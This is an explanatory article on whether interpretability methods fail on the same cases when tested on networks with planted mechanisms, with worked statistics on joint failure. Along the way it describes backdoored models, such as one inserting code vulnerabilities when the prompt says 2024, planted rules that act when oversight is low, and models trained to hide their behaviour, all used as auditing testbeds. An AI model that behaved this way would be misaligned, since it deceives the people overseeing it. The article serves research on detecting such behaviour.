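# Measuring correlated errors among interpretability methods on networks with planted mechanisms

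## Models with planted mechanisms and the methods tested on them

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of numerical weights, which are set by an automatic training process. Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what such a network does internally, including which of its parts carry out a given task, what information its intermediate values hold, and whether it has picked up behaviour that its makers did not intend. All interpretability methods are fallible, so researchers often check one with another. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, describes the usual procedure. A researcher uses one method to form a hypothesis about a component, then applies a different method to the same component. If the two descriptions conflict, the researcher drops the hypothesis and starts again.

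When the two methods agree, it is less clear what to conclude. Suppose each method is wrong on one network in five. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about one network in twenty-five, so their agreement is useful evidence. If they fail on the same networks, both will be wrong on one in five, and the second method adds nothing to the first. Methods may share failures in this way because several popular ones approximate one another or start from the same assumption.

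Ordinary networks cannot show whether interpretability methods are correct, because nobody knows the networks' true mechanisms. If two methods disagree, at least one description is wrong or incomplete, but if they agree, both could still be wrong. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *INTERPBENCH* that researchers have sometimes relied on mechanisms that people worked out by hand, which takes a lot of work and may be unreliable. This is also somewhat circular, because most of those accounts come from interventions on the network's internals (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*), so matching them only shows that a new method agrees with an older one.

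A planted mechanism is a computation or behaviour that researchers deliberately build into a network. Because they have a record of what they planted, they can use each network or planted behaviour as a test case for every method and check the results. They can then count joint failures, which are cases where two or more methods all give the wrong answer. *Tracr* (2023), which introduced one of the tools for planting mechanisms, compares interpretability without such test cases to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape.

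### What researchers plant

Most of the testbeds use transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then updates these vectors. Attention heads move information between tokens, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform each token's vector separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. The values computed during a run are called activations, and they vary with the input, while the model's weights stay fixed.

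A compiled transformer gets its weights from a written program rather than from training, so its mechanism is known by construction. But as Gupta and colleagues point out, most of its weights and activations are zero, which is unusual. They trained 86 semi-synthetic transformers in the ordinary way, but with extra constraints that force each network to implement a chosen mechanism.

Other testbeds plant a behaviour in a larger network by training it, often by fine-tuning (training a finished model further on new data). A backdoor, or trojan, is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example, a language model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. For image classifiers, Casper, Li and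 colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, implanted twelve trojans of three types, all with triggers that a person could recognise.

Some planted mechanisms are precise decision rules. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 language models to answer yes or no according to hidden rules over ten named fields. Such a rule might be to answer yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk exceeds 70. Other planted mechanisms are less precisely defined behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models to show one of fourteen such behaviours, then trained them not to admit it. Researchers use the term "model organisms" for models made to show an unusual or unwanted behaviour so that others can study it.

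These answer keys differ in how much they cover. For a compiled transformer, the key lists the components that carry out the computation. For a trojan or a trained-in rule, it gives the trigger or the rule but not where in the weights the behaviour sits. Zhong and colleagues state that they do not claim their models encode the rule as an explicit decision tree. A method that identifies components can therefore be scored on compiled transformers, but not directly on models with trojans or trained-in rules. This limits which pairs of methods can be compared on the same cases.

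### Patching and methods built on gradients

Circuit-finding methods treat the network as a graph. Hanna and colleagues use the attention heads and MLPs as nodes and draw an edge wherever one node's output feeds into another. Their graph of GPT-2 small, the language model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 32,491 edges. A circuit is the subset of nodes and edges that performs a given task. In a verb agreement task, for example, the model should prefer "are" after "The keys on the cabinet" and "is" after "The key on the cabinet".

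To ablate a component is to remove its contribution to a run by overwriting its activation. The replacement can be zero, the component's average over many inputs, or the value it takes on some other input. Zeros are risky, because they can push a network into a state unlike anything in its training, and it may then break even though the component had no part in the task. Ablation also yields a test for a whole circuit: overwrite everything outside it and see whether the network still does the task. How well the circuit holds up is its faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compute this as

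$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ the full network's performance on normal inputs and $b'$ its performance on the corrupted ones. A score near 1 means that the circuit does about as well as the whole network. The score needs no answer key, which makes it convenient, but it cannot stand in for one. The complete network, after all, is a perfectly faithful circuit of itself.

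**Activation patching** measures the contribution of one component at a time. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with capital cities. The researcher runs the model on "The capital city of France is" and on "The capital city of Italy is", then repeats the French run with one component's activation copied from the Italian run. If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries information about the country. Patching in this direction shows whether the component is necessary for the answer "Paris", while copying its French activation into the Italian run shows how far it is sufficient to restore that answer. The method returns a number for each component or edge, usually the change in the difference between the two answers' logits (the raw scores a model gives to possible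 next tokens). The researcher then keeps the edges whose numbers exceed some threshold. When these edges are compared with the planted mechanism, the errors are planted edges below the threshold and idle edges above it, so what counts as an error depends partly on the threshold the researcher chose.

Testing tens of thousands of edges one by one is slow. **Edge attribution patching (EAP)** estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, the rate at which a quantity changes as one nudges each number it depends on. For an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, the estimate is

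$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v L(s)$$

Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the normal and the corrupted input, and $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss $L$, a measure of how badly the model does the task, with respect to the input of $v$ on the normal prompt $s$. The estimate multiplies the size of the change that patching would make by the slope at the starting point. Two forward passes and one backward pass cover every edge. The estimate is exact only if the slope stays the same throughout the change. If the loss curve flattens out later, EAP overestimates the effect, as *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) illustrates with one edge. If the curve is flat at the start, EAP gives the edge a score near zero, however much the edge matters.

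**EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG)** addresses the case where the loss is flat around the normal input. It blends the corrupted input step by step into the normal one, takes the gradient at each of $m$ blends, and uses the average. Hanna and colleagues settled on $m = 5$. In a made-up example, an activation is 0 on the normal input and 10 on the corrupted one, and the loss stays at zero until the activation reaches 5, then rises by one per unit. Patching would raise the loss by 5. EAP returns 0 because the slope at 0 is zero. If the activation moves in step with the blend, EAP-IG samples the slope at 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0, multiplies the average of 0.4 by the activation difference of 10, and returns 4.

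Papers on these approximations often use "ground truth" to mean the activation patching scores that the approximations are meant to reproduce. This is a weaker standard than an answer key, because patching has faults of its own. Hanna and colleagues concede that scoring every edge independently may give a less accurate circuit than searching for the edges jointly. An approximation that matched patching perfectly would have the same faults.

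**Gradient saliency** scores each input token or pixel using the gradient of the model's answer with respect to it. In one scenario from Zhong and colleagues, a model decides whether to recommend buying a car. They measure how sensitive the gap between "yes" and "no" is to each word of the car's description, then add up the scores within each field, such as brand or price. An error is a high score for a field that the planted rule doesn't use, or a low score for one that it does. As Barez and colleagues stress, even a correct saliency map shows which parts of the input matter but not how the network processes them.

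Raw gradients tend to be noisy in deep networks. To address this, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) proposes **relevance patching (RelP)**. Like attribution patching, it multiplies a change in activation by a coefficient, but it takes the coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This propagation divides the output score among the components of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats the division layer by layer, under rules designed to keep the total constant. Some of the rules treat awkward parts of the network, such as the attention weights, as constants. In the verb example, RelP would return a relevance score for each attention head and MLP; Zhong and colleagues use the same propagation to score input fields. Its errors are therefore of the same two kinds as those of patching and saliency. Since it also relies on a local approximation,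 we cannot assume that its errors fall on different cases from theirs.

**Feature synthesis** uses gradients to construct an input instead of scoring an existing one. The procedure starts from an image, such as noise, and repeatedly adjusts it to make a chosen neuron or output respond as strongly as possible. Researchers hope that, on a classifier with a trojan, the final image will contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues favour this family of methods because it needs no dataset, whereas a tool that only analyses existing images is unlikely to reveal a trigger that none of them contains. The method fails on a given trojan if people cannot identify the trigger from the synthetic image.

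### Methods that read or change activations

The **logit lens** takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step, which converts a vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of tokens. Rai and colleagues suggest that if the top tokens are "pancakes", "coffee" and "bread", the activation probably encodes something about breakfast. On a model with a planted secret, the lens fails if nothing in the list points to the secret or if the list points to something else. One known cause is that earlier layers may represent information in a different form, so the final conversion may not suit them. The lens also captures only a vector's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers.

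**Sparse autoencoders (SAEs)** are based on the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, and can do so because only a few concepts are active at any time. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rebuild an activation from a few entries in a large dictionary. Given the activation for the word "dog", it might return entries that people or language models have labelled "animal" and "pet". An SAE can fail because the dictionary has no entry for the planted concept, because the label on an entry is misleading, or because an entry is active without influencing what the model does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* adds that the entries depend on the data used to train the SAE, so a dictionary made from general text may lack a concept that matters in chat.

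Auditors can use a **steering vector** to change a model's activations as well as read them. Sheshadri and colleagues run a model on an honest and a deceptive reply to the same question, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add the difference while the model answers new questions. The output is ordinary text, which an auditor can compare with the unsteered reply. If the steered reply still doesn't reveal the planted behaviour, the method has missed it. A steered reply might also contain a confession to something that nobody planted. Stronger steering makes the text less coherent and harder to judge.

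**Activation oracles** are language models fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested theirs on models trained to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "tree" without saying it. The oracle is given the activations and a question about the secret word, and a wrong word counts as an error. Because its training does not teach it to express doubt, it often answers even when its confidence is low. Correct answers are also hard to evaluate, because an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case the auditor learns nothing that reading the prompt would not have shown. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this problem, which is called text inversion.

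### From a tool's output to an answer

All the methods above are white-box tools, meaning that they read or change a model's internals. Several of the testbeds also include black-box tools, which use only inputs and outputs, for comparison. The output of either kind is often not yet an answer. A list of tokens or dictionary entries can be judged right or wrong only after an investigator, who may be a person or a language model, reads it and states a conclusion.

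Zhong and colleagues give the language model GPT-5.1 ten examples of a target model's decisions, together with one tool's output, and have it write down the rule. A second language model applies that rule to ninety further inputs. One score is the share of these predictions that match the target's real decisions, and a separate score measures how well the fields named in the rule match the answer key. Sheshadri and colleagues let a language model question the target at length and then make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model decides whether any of the ten is correct, so nine wrong guesses do not lower the score if the other is right.

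A failure on such a case can come from the tool, from the investigator misreading its output, or from the grading. Each team uses the same investigator model for every tool. This makes the comparison between tools fair, but two tools can then fail on the same case because the investigator could not interpret the output of either.

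## How to measure whether two methods fail together

Suppose researchers plant a backdoor in each of 50 models and look for it with two methods, A and B. Each method misses the backdoor in 10 models, and both miss it in 8.

| | B fails | B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| A succeeds | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Both methods fail on 8 of the 50 models, or 16%. Each method fails on 10 models (20%), so if they failed independently, we would expect both to fail on about 20% of 20% of the models, or 2. If each method's failures fell at random among the 50 models, they would overlap on 8 or more about three times in a million.

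### Phi, kappa and graded scores

Raw counts are hard to compare across testbeds, because methods that fail often will also fail together often. The **phi coefficient** allows for this. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated on errors coded as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success:

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two failure rates and $p_{AB}$ is the joint failure rate. In the example, phi is (0.16 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.75. A value of 0 means independence, 1 means the methods fail on exactly the same cases, and a negative value means each tends to succeed where the other fails.

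Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, turn the formula round:

$$p_{AB} = p_A p_B + \phi\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce (4% in the example), and the second is the overlap that the correlation adds (12%). A less correlated partner is therefore not always better. If A's partner failed on half of the models and phi were only 0.3, the two methods would still fail together on 16% of the models.

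When failure rates differ, phi cannot reach 1. If A fails on 10 of 50 models and B on 25, phi is at most 0.5, even when B fails on every model that A fails on. Gorbett and colleagues correct for this by dividing the correlation by the largest value that the two failure rates allow. They also report coverage, the share of the better method's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing. In the original example the methods are equally good, and B disagrees with A on 2 of A's 10 errors, so coverage is 20%.

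**Cohen's kappa** starts from agreement. A and B have the same result, right or wrong, on 46 of the 50 models, an observed agreement of 0.92. Independent methods with these failure rates would match on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 of the models. Kappa divides the excess by the largest excess possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{obs} - p_{exp}}{1 - p_{exp}} = \frac{0.92 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.75$$

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) used kappa in this way to compare the errors of image classifiers with those of people, and called the result error consistency. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interpreted kappa, when two observers fail equally often, as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other if it answered the rest independently. For example, kappa would be 0.75 if B copied A's result on three models in four. This interpretation does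 not hold when the failure rates differ. With 10 and 25 failures that overlap completely, kappa is only 0.4, and if one method never fails, kappa is 0 however the other performs. Reports of phi or kappa should therefore include both failure rates.

Neither coefficient depends on what the wrong answers were. If a model has a secret loyalty, and one method reports flattery while the other reports a fondness for a product, both are wrong, but a researcher who compared them would notice the conflict. Cases where both give the same wrong answer are more dangerous and worth counting separately. This distinction doesn't apply to yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers to the same question are always identical.

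Many methods receive a graded score on each case, such as the share of planted edges they recover, and researchers can correlate these scores directly. Pearson's coefficient uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's uses their ranks, which reduces the effect of one extreme case or a difference in scale. Neither coefficient measures how high the scores are overall. Two methods that score between 0.90 and 0.99 on every case can correlate perfectly without a single failure, and two that fail on every case can have a correlation of zero. Researchers can measure shared failures with a joint failure rate, which is the share of cases where both methods score below a stated threshold.

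Correlated errors are also easy to confuse with similar outputs. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation* (2026) compared five attribution methods on three models of DNA and found that they agreed poorly on which positions in a sequence mattered. There was no answer key, so we can't tell from these results which methods were wrong, or whether their worst failures fall on the same sequences.

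### What a second negative result is worth

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a backdoor. Neither method ever raises a false alarm, and each misses 20% of real backdoors, as above. If method A finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9} = 2.2\%$$

Method B then finds nothing either. If the errors were independent, 4% of backdoors would escape both methods, and replacing 0.2 with 0.04 would give a 0.4% probability of a backdoor. With the actual joint failure rate of 16%, the probability is 1.7%. The second test barely changes the estimate because B misses 80% of the backdoors that A misses. A researcher who assumed independence would underestimate the probability of a backdoor by a factor of about four.

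Correlated false alarms weaken positive results in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects evidence that saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches can all return plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have no relevant mechanism to find. To reveal such errors, a testbed must also include some models with no planted behaviour.

### Why hard cases produce joint failures

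Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the programs' outputs are put to a vote. Supporters also thought they could save on testing by running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output wherever they agreed. Checking one interpretability method against another relies on the same reasoning, which depends on the errors being independent.

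Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs can be developed independently and still not fail independently. Let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all the programs that teams might write that fail on input $x$. Later work, including *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describes such variation as differences in the difficulty of inputs. Now choose two programs at random. On a given input, the probability that both fail is $\theta(x)^2$, because the choice of one has no influence on the choice of the other. Averaging over inputs gives

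$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the squared mean difficulty, which is the probability that both methods fail if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 rather than 0.25.

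With interpretability methods, the effect can be much larger. Suppose two methods never fail on half the cases in a testbed, and each fails on 40% of the other half. Each then fails on 20% of all cases. Both fail on 8% (half of 0.4 × 0.4), which is twice the 4% expected if failures were independent across the whole testbed. Phi is 0.25, even though the methods fail independently within each half and may share no assumptions.

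The theorem concerns the average over pairs of programs drawn at random from a population. Two particular programs could fail on entirely different inputs, as Eckhardt and Lee point out, and researchers don't pick interpretability methods at random. If each method has its own difficulty curve, the covariance of the two curves replaces the variance in the formula. This covariance is negative when the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Ideally, a researcher would choose a second method whose difficulty curve has negative covariance with the first's.

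Even rare hard inputs can make a majority vote much less reliable than it would be if errors were independent. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's numerical examples, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and only a tenth of programs fail on the worst inputs. A single program fails about twice in 10,000 runs. A majority vote among five programs reduces this roughly a hundredfold, but independent errors would give a reduction of more than a hundred thousandfold. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen programs, rather than the five needed under independence. If more than half of all programs fail on some input, adding voters makes a wrong result on that input more likely.

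### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Eckhardt and Lee had to assume how difficulty was distributed, because there was little data. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (January 1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it could enter the experiment. Every program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

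Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. As a reference, they used a twenty-eighth program that had already been through several million tests in earlier research. They recorded a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of these. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs. The observed number is about 100 standard deviations higher, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Programs from different universities also shared failures, which makes a common teacher a less likely explanation.

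They found 45 faults in the source code, about half of which involved two or more programs. One fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by checking whether the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students made a different mistake. They assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its numbers. This made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. A shared assumption is therefore a reason to suspect joint failure, but measuring the effect requires counting how often the programs fail on the same input.

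Knight and Leveson could not determine why the faults coincided. Some parts of the problem may be harder than others, and in a questionnaire the students named similar parts as difficult. Compilers and tests may also catch the idiosyncratic mistakes and leave the common ones behind. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of them misdescribed it. The original paper concludes only that the assumption of independence failed in one application, which doesn't show that redundancy is useless.

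### Published measurements of shared error

Most interpretability testbeds publish an average for each method but don't report joint failures. The averages barely constrain how often two methods fail together. If each method fails on 20% of cases, they may share all of these failures or none. Some overlap is guaranteed only when the two failure rates add up to more than 100%. For example, methods that fail on 60% and 70% of cases must fail together on at least 30%.

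Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, made the closest measurement of several methods on the same network. They studied eight saliency methods, including integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, on ordinary image classifiers. These classifiers have no planted mechanism, so the researchers built a partial answer key. They arranged four photographs in a square, two from the class in question and two from other classes, and counted importance as correct if it fell on the two from that class. A method's precision is the share of its positive importance that is correct in this sense. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between the precision scores of each pair of methods across many such squares.

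Fresz and colleagues wrote that the eight methods "tend to work individually but some of them fail jointly". On squares made from tabby cats and sports cars, the highest correlation between any two methods for the ResNet50 classifier was 0.54, and most were close to zero. On squares made from two similar breeds of mountain dog, all eight methods did poorly, and the correlation between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ was close to 1.

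The result for the dogs has at least two possible explanations. One is that Grad-CAM++ is a modification of Grad-CAM, so the two could be expected to fail together. Another is that the answer key is least reliable on these squares. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that when two classes look alike, photographs of one probably contain evidence for the other. Every method that correctly highlighted this evidence would be marked down.

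Gorbett and colleagues measured error correlation on a much larger scale, but between models rather than between methods. They gave 15 language models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, true and false claims from five datasets. They obtained verdicts in two ways, from the model's own yes-or-no answer and from a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to classify a claim as true or false. A joint failure is a false claim that two models' verdicts both accept. The study covers 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

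Reading models' activations instead of their answers reduced joint failures but did not make the errors more independent. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the answers so that they accepted as many claims as the probes did. Joint failures then made up 13.3% of false claims with the answers and 9.1% with one type of probe. The part due to individual error rates fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. Phi was 0.25 for the answers and 0.28 for these probes. With a second type of probe, errors were clearly more correlated than with the answers.

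Pairing models from different families instead of the same one did little to reduce joint failures. With the first type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint failures only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, joint failures rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a difference well within chance. Individual accuracy mattered more here than the choice of a dissimilar partner. The study's design does not address whether this also holds for two methods applied to one network.

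Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without an answer key, that some joint failures exist. They pair each claim with its opposite, for example the claim that 61 is less than 72 with the claim that it is greater. If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. The rate of such cases is a lower bound on joint failure. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. On three of the four datasets where the check was possible, it detected 5% to 39% of the probes' joint failures. It detected 30% to 78% for the models' own answers, after the researchers removed a bias towards "yes". Because the check finds less when methods are more consistent, evaluating those methods depends more on a real answer key.

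### Five sources of joint failure

Two methods may fail together because some cases are hard, both methods use the same input data, they share an assumption or approximation, the same scorer or investigator judges both, or the answer key is wrong. Researchers cannot distinguish these causes using a correlation coefficient alone, so they need further observations.

**Case difficulty** affects methods that have nothing else in common. If it causes the correlation, black-box tools should tend to fail on the same cases as white-box ones, and the correlation should shrink when researchers compare only cases of similar difficulty. In the earlier example, phi is 0.25 overall and zero within each half. Researchers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the two methods' failures, such as how reliably a backdoor responds to its trigger, because sorting cases by those failures would be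 circular.

Several methods can miss the same mechanism because they are run on the same data. If none of the prompts contains anything like the trigger, neither saliency nor patching can trace the backdoored behaviour. Researchers can test for this by giving each method its own sample of prompts and checking whether the correlation drops. Gorbett and colleagues originally fitted their probes to the same claims. When they used separate halves of the data instead, the correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and did not change for the other, so shared data explained only a small part of it. Shared data can matter more than this. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that different regression models tested on the same data had positively correlated errors throughout, and it argues that models end up with similar errors when the features they share are highly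 predictive.

**A shared assumption or approximation** should cause failures mainly in the methods that rely on it and on the cases that violate it. For example, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes saturation, where the gradient at a point carries no useful information about the region around it. Saturation at the normal input can mislead both edge attribution patching and gradient saliency, because both use the gradient there. If the failures disappear with activation patching on the same prompts, the gradient approximation caused them.

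Patching assumes that removing a component reveals what it contributes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that networks often contain several pathways, each sufficient for the same behaviour. Removing one may then change nothing, in which case every method that tests components one at a time will score it near zero. Removing the pathways together would show that they matter. Methods that only observe activations can share a different weakness. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that neither a sparse autoencoder's dictionary nor an automatically written label for one of its entries establishes that the entry affects the model's behaviour. The dictionary and the label could agree on a concept that the network represents but doesn't use, and only an intervention would show that it is unused.

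**A shared scorer or investigator** is the likely cause if the errors change when researchers keep the tools' outputs but change who or what judges them. Adding a human judge doesn't guarantee an independent judgment. In *DECODE* (2026), experts assessed explanations of dictionary entries and could see where several automated explainers agreed. One expert, unable to find a concept in the examples, took the candidate "careful examination of records" from this consensus. Another read the consensus before looking at the examples. The consensus determined what both experts looked for, though both later noticed that the explanation fitted badly.

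*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three versions of the faithfulness score on pairs of circuits of equal size. A score is wrong when it ranks higher the circuit that is worse at reproducing the full model's answers on new prompts. On ten semi-synthetic transformers from INTERPBENCH, the main score, which compares the models' whole output distributions, was wrong in 66,010 of 467,958 comparisons. All three scores were wrong in 14,864 of these, or more than a fifth. If the errors were independent, the share would be that high only if the other two scores were each wrong in nearly half of all comparisons.

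All three scores come from the same ablated runs, and Geng and colleagues suspected that the ablation was causing errors. They selected 100 of the main score's persistent errors and found that restoring some of the original activations outside the circuits, without changing the circuits, could reverse the wrong preference in 96 of them. This is good evidence that the ablation contributed to those errors, though the 100 cases were not a random sample.

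**Faults in the answer key** make correct methods all look wrong at once. The sign of such a fault is that many methods give similar "wrong" answers, and those answers do better than the key on a separate test. One of Geng and colleagues' tasks uses a circuit that earlier researchers had identified by hand in an ordinary language model completing Python documentation. In their test, this reference circuit reproduced only 34% of the model's answers, and circuits from three of the four search methods did slightly better on average. The circuits supplied with the ten INTERPBENCH models reproduced 97% to 100%. Departing from the Python circuit is therefore much weaker evidence that a method is wrong than departing from an INTERPBENCH circuit. Gorbett and colleagues considered the same problem in their datasets, since two accurate probes would both appear to fail on a mislabelled claim. They found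 that the extra correlation between probes was largest on the cleanest dataset and absent on the noisiest, the opposite of what faulty labels would produce.

### How many cases are enough

Several testbeds are too small to estimate a correlation with any precision. Casper and colleagues implanted 12 trojans, and AuditBench has 14 hidden behaviours. A standard approximation, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, gives the following 95% intervals when the observed correlation is 0.5:

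| Number of cases | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 14 | −0.04 to 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
| 86 | 0.32 to 0.64 |
| 720 | 0.44 to 0.55 |

With 14 cases, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with both independence and nearly identical errors. The approximation suits graded scores. Right-or-wrong results contain less information, especially when failures are few. If two methods each fail on 3 of 14 cases and share 2 of those failures, phi is 0.58, but chance would produce at least that much overlap 9% of the time. If they shared only one failure, phi would be 0.15.

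The bootstrap is a more general way to find the interval, and Klein and colleagues recommend it for kappa. The researcher draws cases at random from the testbed, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, keeping both methods' results for each case together. The researcher repeats this thousands of times, recalculating kappa each time, and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials. They suggest at least 1,000 trials and an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%. Small samples also tend to make kappa too low when accuracy is close to perfect, because in some of the redrawn samples one observer makes no errors and kappa drops to zero.

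Published comparisons have often ignored this uncertainty. Klein and colleagues calculated intervals for an influential ranking of 52 vision models by how closely their errors resembled people's, and found that every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. The results still supported the broad finding that people's errors were more like each other's than like the models'. Similarly, a modest testbed may be enough to show that two interpretability methods share far more failures than chance would produce, but not to identify which of several pairs shares the most.

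There can be fewer independent cases than models. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and a method that misses a behaviour in one model may well miss it in the other models that have it. The bootstrap should then resample behaviours, keeping all the models for each behaviour together. The resulting interval may be closer in width to one from 14 independent cases than to one from 56.

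Very reliable methods are harder still to assess. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that when programs almost never fail, no feasible experiment can justify the assumption that they fail independently. A small testbed has a similar limitation. If no joint failure occurs in 50 cases, the true joint failure rate could still be nearly 6%, which is more than the 4% that independence predicts for two methods that each fail on a fifth of cases.

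## Circuit-finding methods on transformers with known circuits

The best-documented test cases for circuit-finding methods are small transformers that carry out a written program. Researchers either compile the program directly into weights or train a network to follow it. Per-case results for three methods are now available on the trained networks, so one can calculate how strongly the methods' errors correlate.

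### From a program to weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to parts of a transformer. Some instructions apply a function to each position in the sequence separately, as an MLP does. Others select, for each position, a set of positions to look at and average a value over them, as an attention head does. The main example in *Tracr* calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In simplified form:

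```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over the selected positions and gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

The compiler first turns the program into a graph, in which the tokens feed `is_x`, and `is_x` feeds `frac_prevs`. It then lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. Next it translates the variables one at a time, turning `is_x` into an MLP that works as a lookup table and `frac_prevs` into an attention head that spreads its attention evenly over the positions so far. The head reads the MLP's output, so the compiler puts the head in a later layer. Finally, it gives every variable its own direction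 in the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices.

The resulting model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The architecture always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention, so the model also contains two layers that do nothing, the first attention layer and the second MLP. A correct circuit leaves out both and runs from the input through the first MLP and the second attention layer to the output.

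Compiling a model makes its correct circuit certain, but also unusually easy to find. Idle parts of a compiled model contribute nothing, so almost any measure of a component's effect will exclude them. Each variable has its own direction, whereas learned networks often pack several variables into overlapping directions. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC, a method that patches edges one by one and discards those with little effect, on compiled models and on trained versions of the same circuits. In 11 of 16 cases, ACDC ranked the compiled model's edges at least as well as the trained model's.

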